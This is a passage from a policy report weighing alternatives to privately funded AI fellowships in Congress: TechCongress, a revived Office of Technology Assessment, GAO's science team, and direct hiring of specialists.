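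Congress could also limit what fellows do, for example by letting them explain how companies train AI models but not draft a licensing bill. Offices would struggle to keep the two apart, since an explanation of how dangerous a model might be could persuade a senator to support licensing. Stretton's rule avoids this problem because it covers educating lawmakers as well as drafting.

### Refusing corporate money and recruiting generalists

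TechCongress restricts its funding and recruitment rather than what its fellows may do. It refuses corporate money and prefers generalists. Its first funder was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to Bordelon.

The ban on corporate money reduces the risk that a company will pay for staff who write the rules that govern it. However, Horizon already has the same ban, which would not have excluded Hoffman or Moskovitz because they gave their own money. A programme that wanted to exclude wealthy individuals with stakes in AI would need a separate rule.

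Recruiting generalists does more to address unequal power, because it gives the congressional office more say over which subject a fellow works on. The office can still choose AI. In 2023, TechCongress fellows were working on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, argued that their knowledge made them "firmer checks on special interests".

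TechCongress supplies fewer experts on the most advanced models and is also small. It placed 14 fellows in 2025 and aimed to recruit 20 for 2026, compared with Horizon's 35. It also announced new "fellow verticals" for 2026, which usually means specialised tracks, so the difference between the two programmes may be narrowing.

### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress technical advice without private donors. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or on behalf of the minority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how OTA's reports analysed a technology's likely effects without recommending a particular policy. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for the agency's last decade, and the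 agency relied heavily on contractors.

This arrangement answers all four objections fairly well. Taxpayers paid for the office, its funding was public, and elected members of both parties controlled it. But critics complained that its reports were slow, expensive and sometimes biased, and that other agencies could do the same work. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that conservatives in particular still doubt whether the model suits Congress. The complaint about speed is especially serious for AI, since a long study could be out of date by the time it was published.

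| Public option | Annual cost or size |
|---|---|
| OTA when it closed | $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money |
| An equivalent office now, as estimated by Zach Graves | about $100 million |
| Supporters' most recent request for OTA | $6 million |
| GAO's science and technology team | more than 100 staff |

The cost and staff figures, except the $6 million request, come from Transformer. Graves's estimate is almost four times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but it is tiny compared with the federal budget. The $6 million would fund only a small start.

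Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could bring the office back by funding it and appointing a board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for the same sum for fiscal 2026.

In late October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the Great American AI Act, is a cosponsor. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. That would address the old complaint about speed. But its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year, so Congress would need to decide who paid them and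 which subjects they could work on. The bill doesn't specify any funding.

The closest existing substitute for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the science and technology team that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up in 2019 at Congress's direction. The team started with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to 140. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. A 2019 review, which Takano (2024) described to a House subcommittee, found gaps in the help that GAO and the Congressional Research Service gave, including in quick reports and direct advice. Congress gave both agencies more money but did not create the advisory office that the review recommended.

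Public funding has risks too. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), written for a group that wants OTA back. The committee's vote did not make the cut final, but experts whose budget depends on Congress may have reason to avoid offending its leaders. Congress defunded OTA in 1995 even though it had a bipartisan board.

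### Hiring specialists directly

Even a revived OTA would not fully replace fellows, because it would mostly advise committees while a fellow works inside one office every day. Better-paid permanent staff would be a closer substitute. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, and he blamed tight budgets. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said more money to recruit and keep experts would reduce the need for fellowships.

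Committees are a sensible place to add specialists because they already supply most of the technical knowledge that members' own aides use. But the majority party hires most committee staff, so new posts would help the minority less unless Congress reserved some for it. Members who are not on the relevant committees would also have less control over the specialists' work.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is in that position and plans to recruit an AI fellow to his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time a House member had directly recruited someone to work only on AI.

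Irwin does not say who will pay the fellow. She contrasts the post with the lack of AI-only staff "employed directly" by House members, which suggests that Moran's office will pay from its public budget. If so, the fellow would be an ordinary employee despite the title, and none of the objections to donors would apply. If an outside programme pays, those objections would remain, even though Moran would have chosen the fellow himself. His office could clear this up by publishing the source of the salary.

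Kosar thinks Congress should do this kind of hiring much more widely. He told Transformer that Congress has the constitutional power to make its support agencies whatever size it likes, and asked why it relies on the private sector "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". He broadly supports privately funded fellowships, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, before Congress can build lasting expertise.

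The cost supports Kosar's view that Congress has chosen not to hire more specialists of its own. Horizon's first cohort cost about $193,000 per fellow. At that rate, Congress could employ 35 specialists for about $6.8 million a year, only slightly more than supporters have requested for OTA. Kosar says Congress is reluctant because voters often assume it already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more.

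Pay is a more practical obstacle, because Congress can't match what the leading AI companies offer. Kosar accepts that Congress would not get people at the cutting edge, but thinks it could hire people who know far more than the average legislator. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. In the United States, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025) announced a bipartisan bill in December 2025 to modernise how federal agencies hire AI workers. The bill would help agencies, but not Congress, rely less on borrowed staff.

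### If the fellowships ended and nothing replaced them

Transformer argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when Congress lacks technical knowledge. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it has some interest in defending the fellowships, but people with other funders make similar arguments. Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), written for a group that scrutinises the revolving door between government and business, argues that OTA had given lawmakers a good source of information besides industry.

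Moore's reliance on a technology company when he was an aide supports the claim. Companies also have knowledge that offices need. Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive behind the industry-funded fellowship, told Bordelon that good policy requires talking to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". But those people often work for companies with a stake in the policy. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gave the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but earns money from the sales that Congress wants to restrict.

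Offices that lost their fellows could still ask GAO, the Congressional Research Service, university researchers or civil rights groups. Companies also brief offices that have fellows, so the main loss would be a staff member who could check what the companies said. Offices may plausibly rely more on companies after a fellow leaves, but no one appears to have measured this.

The effects would depend on which fellowships ended. If only Horizon closed, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science could replace some of its fellows. A ban on all outside-funded staff would do much more damage, because the association alone placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies in 2023. Most of them were in programmes unrelated to the industry-funded AI group.

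Ending the fellowships would also leave donors other ways to influence Congress. Coefficient Giving could move the money to think tanks, whose researchers can send proposals to congressional staff, as Jeff Alstott did in 2023. Those researchers would not work under a senator's supervision, and voters would probably find it no easier to learn which offices they had advised. Congress could avoid much of this by hiring its own specialists before restricting the fellowships.
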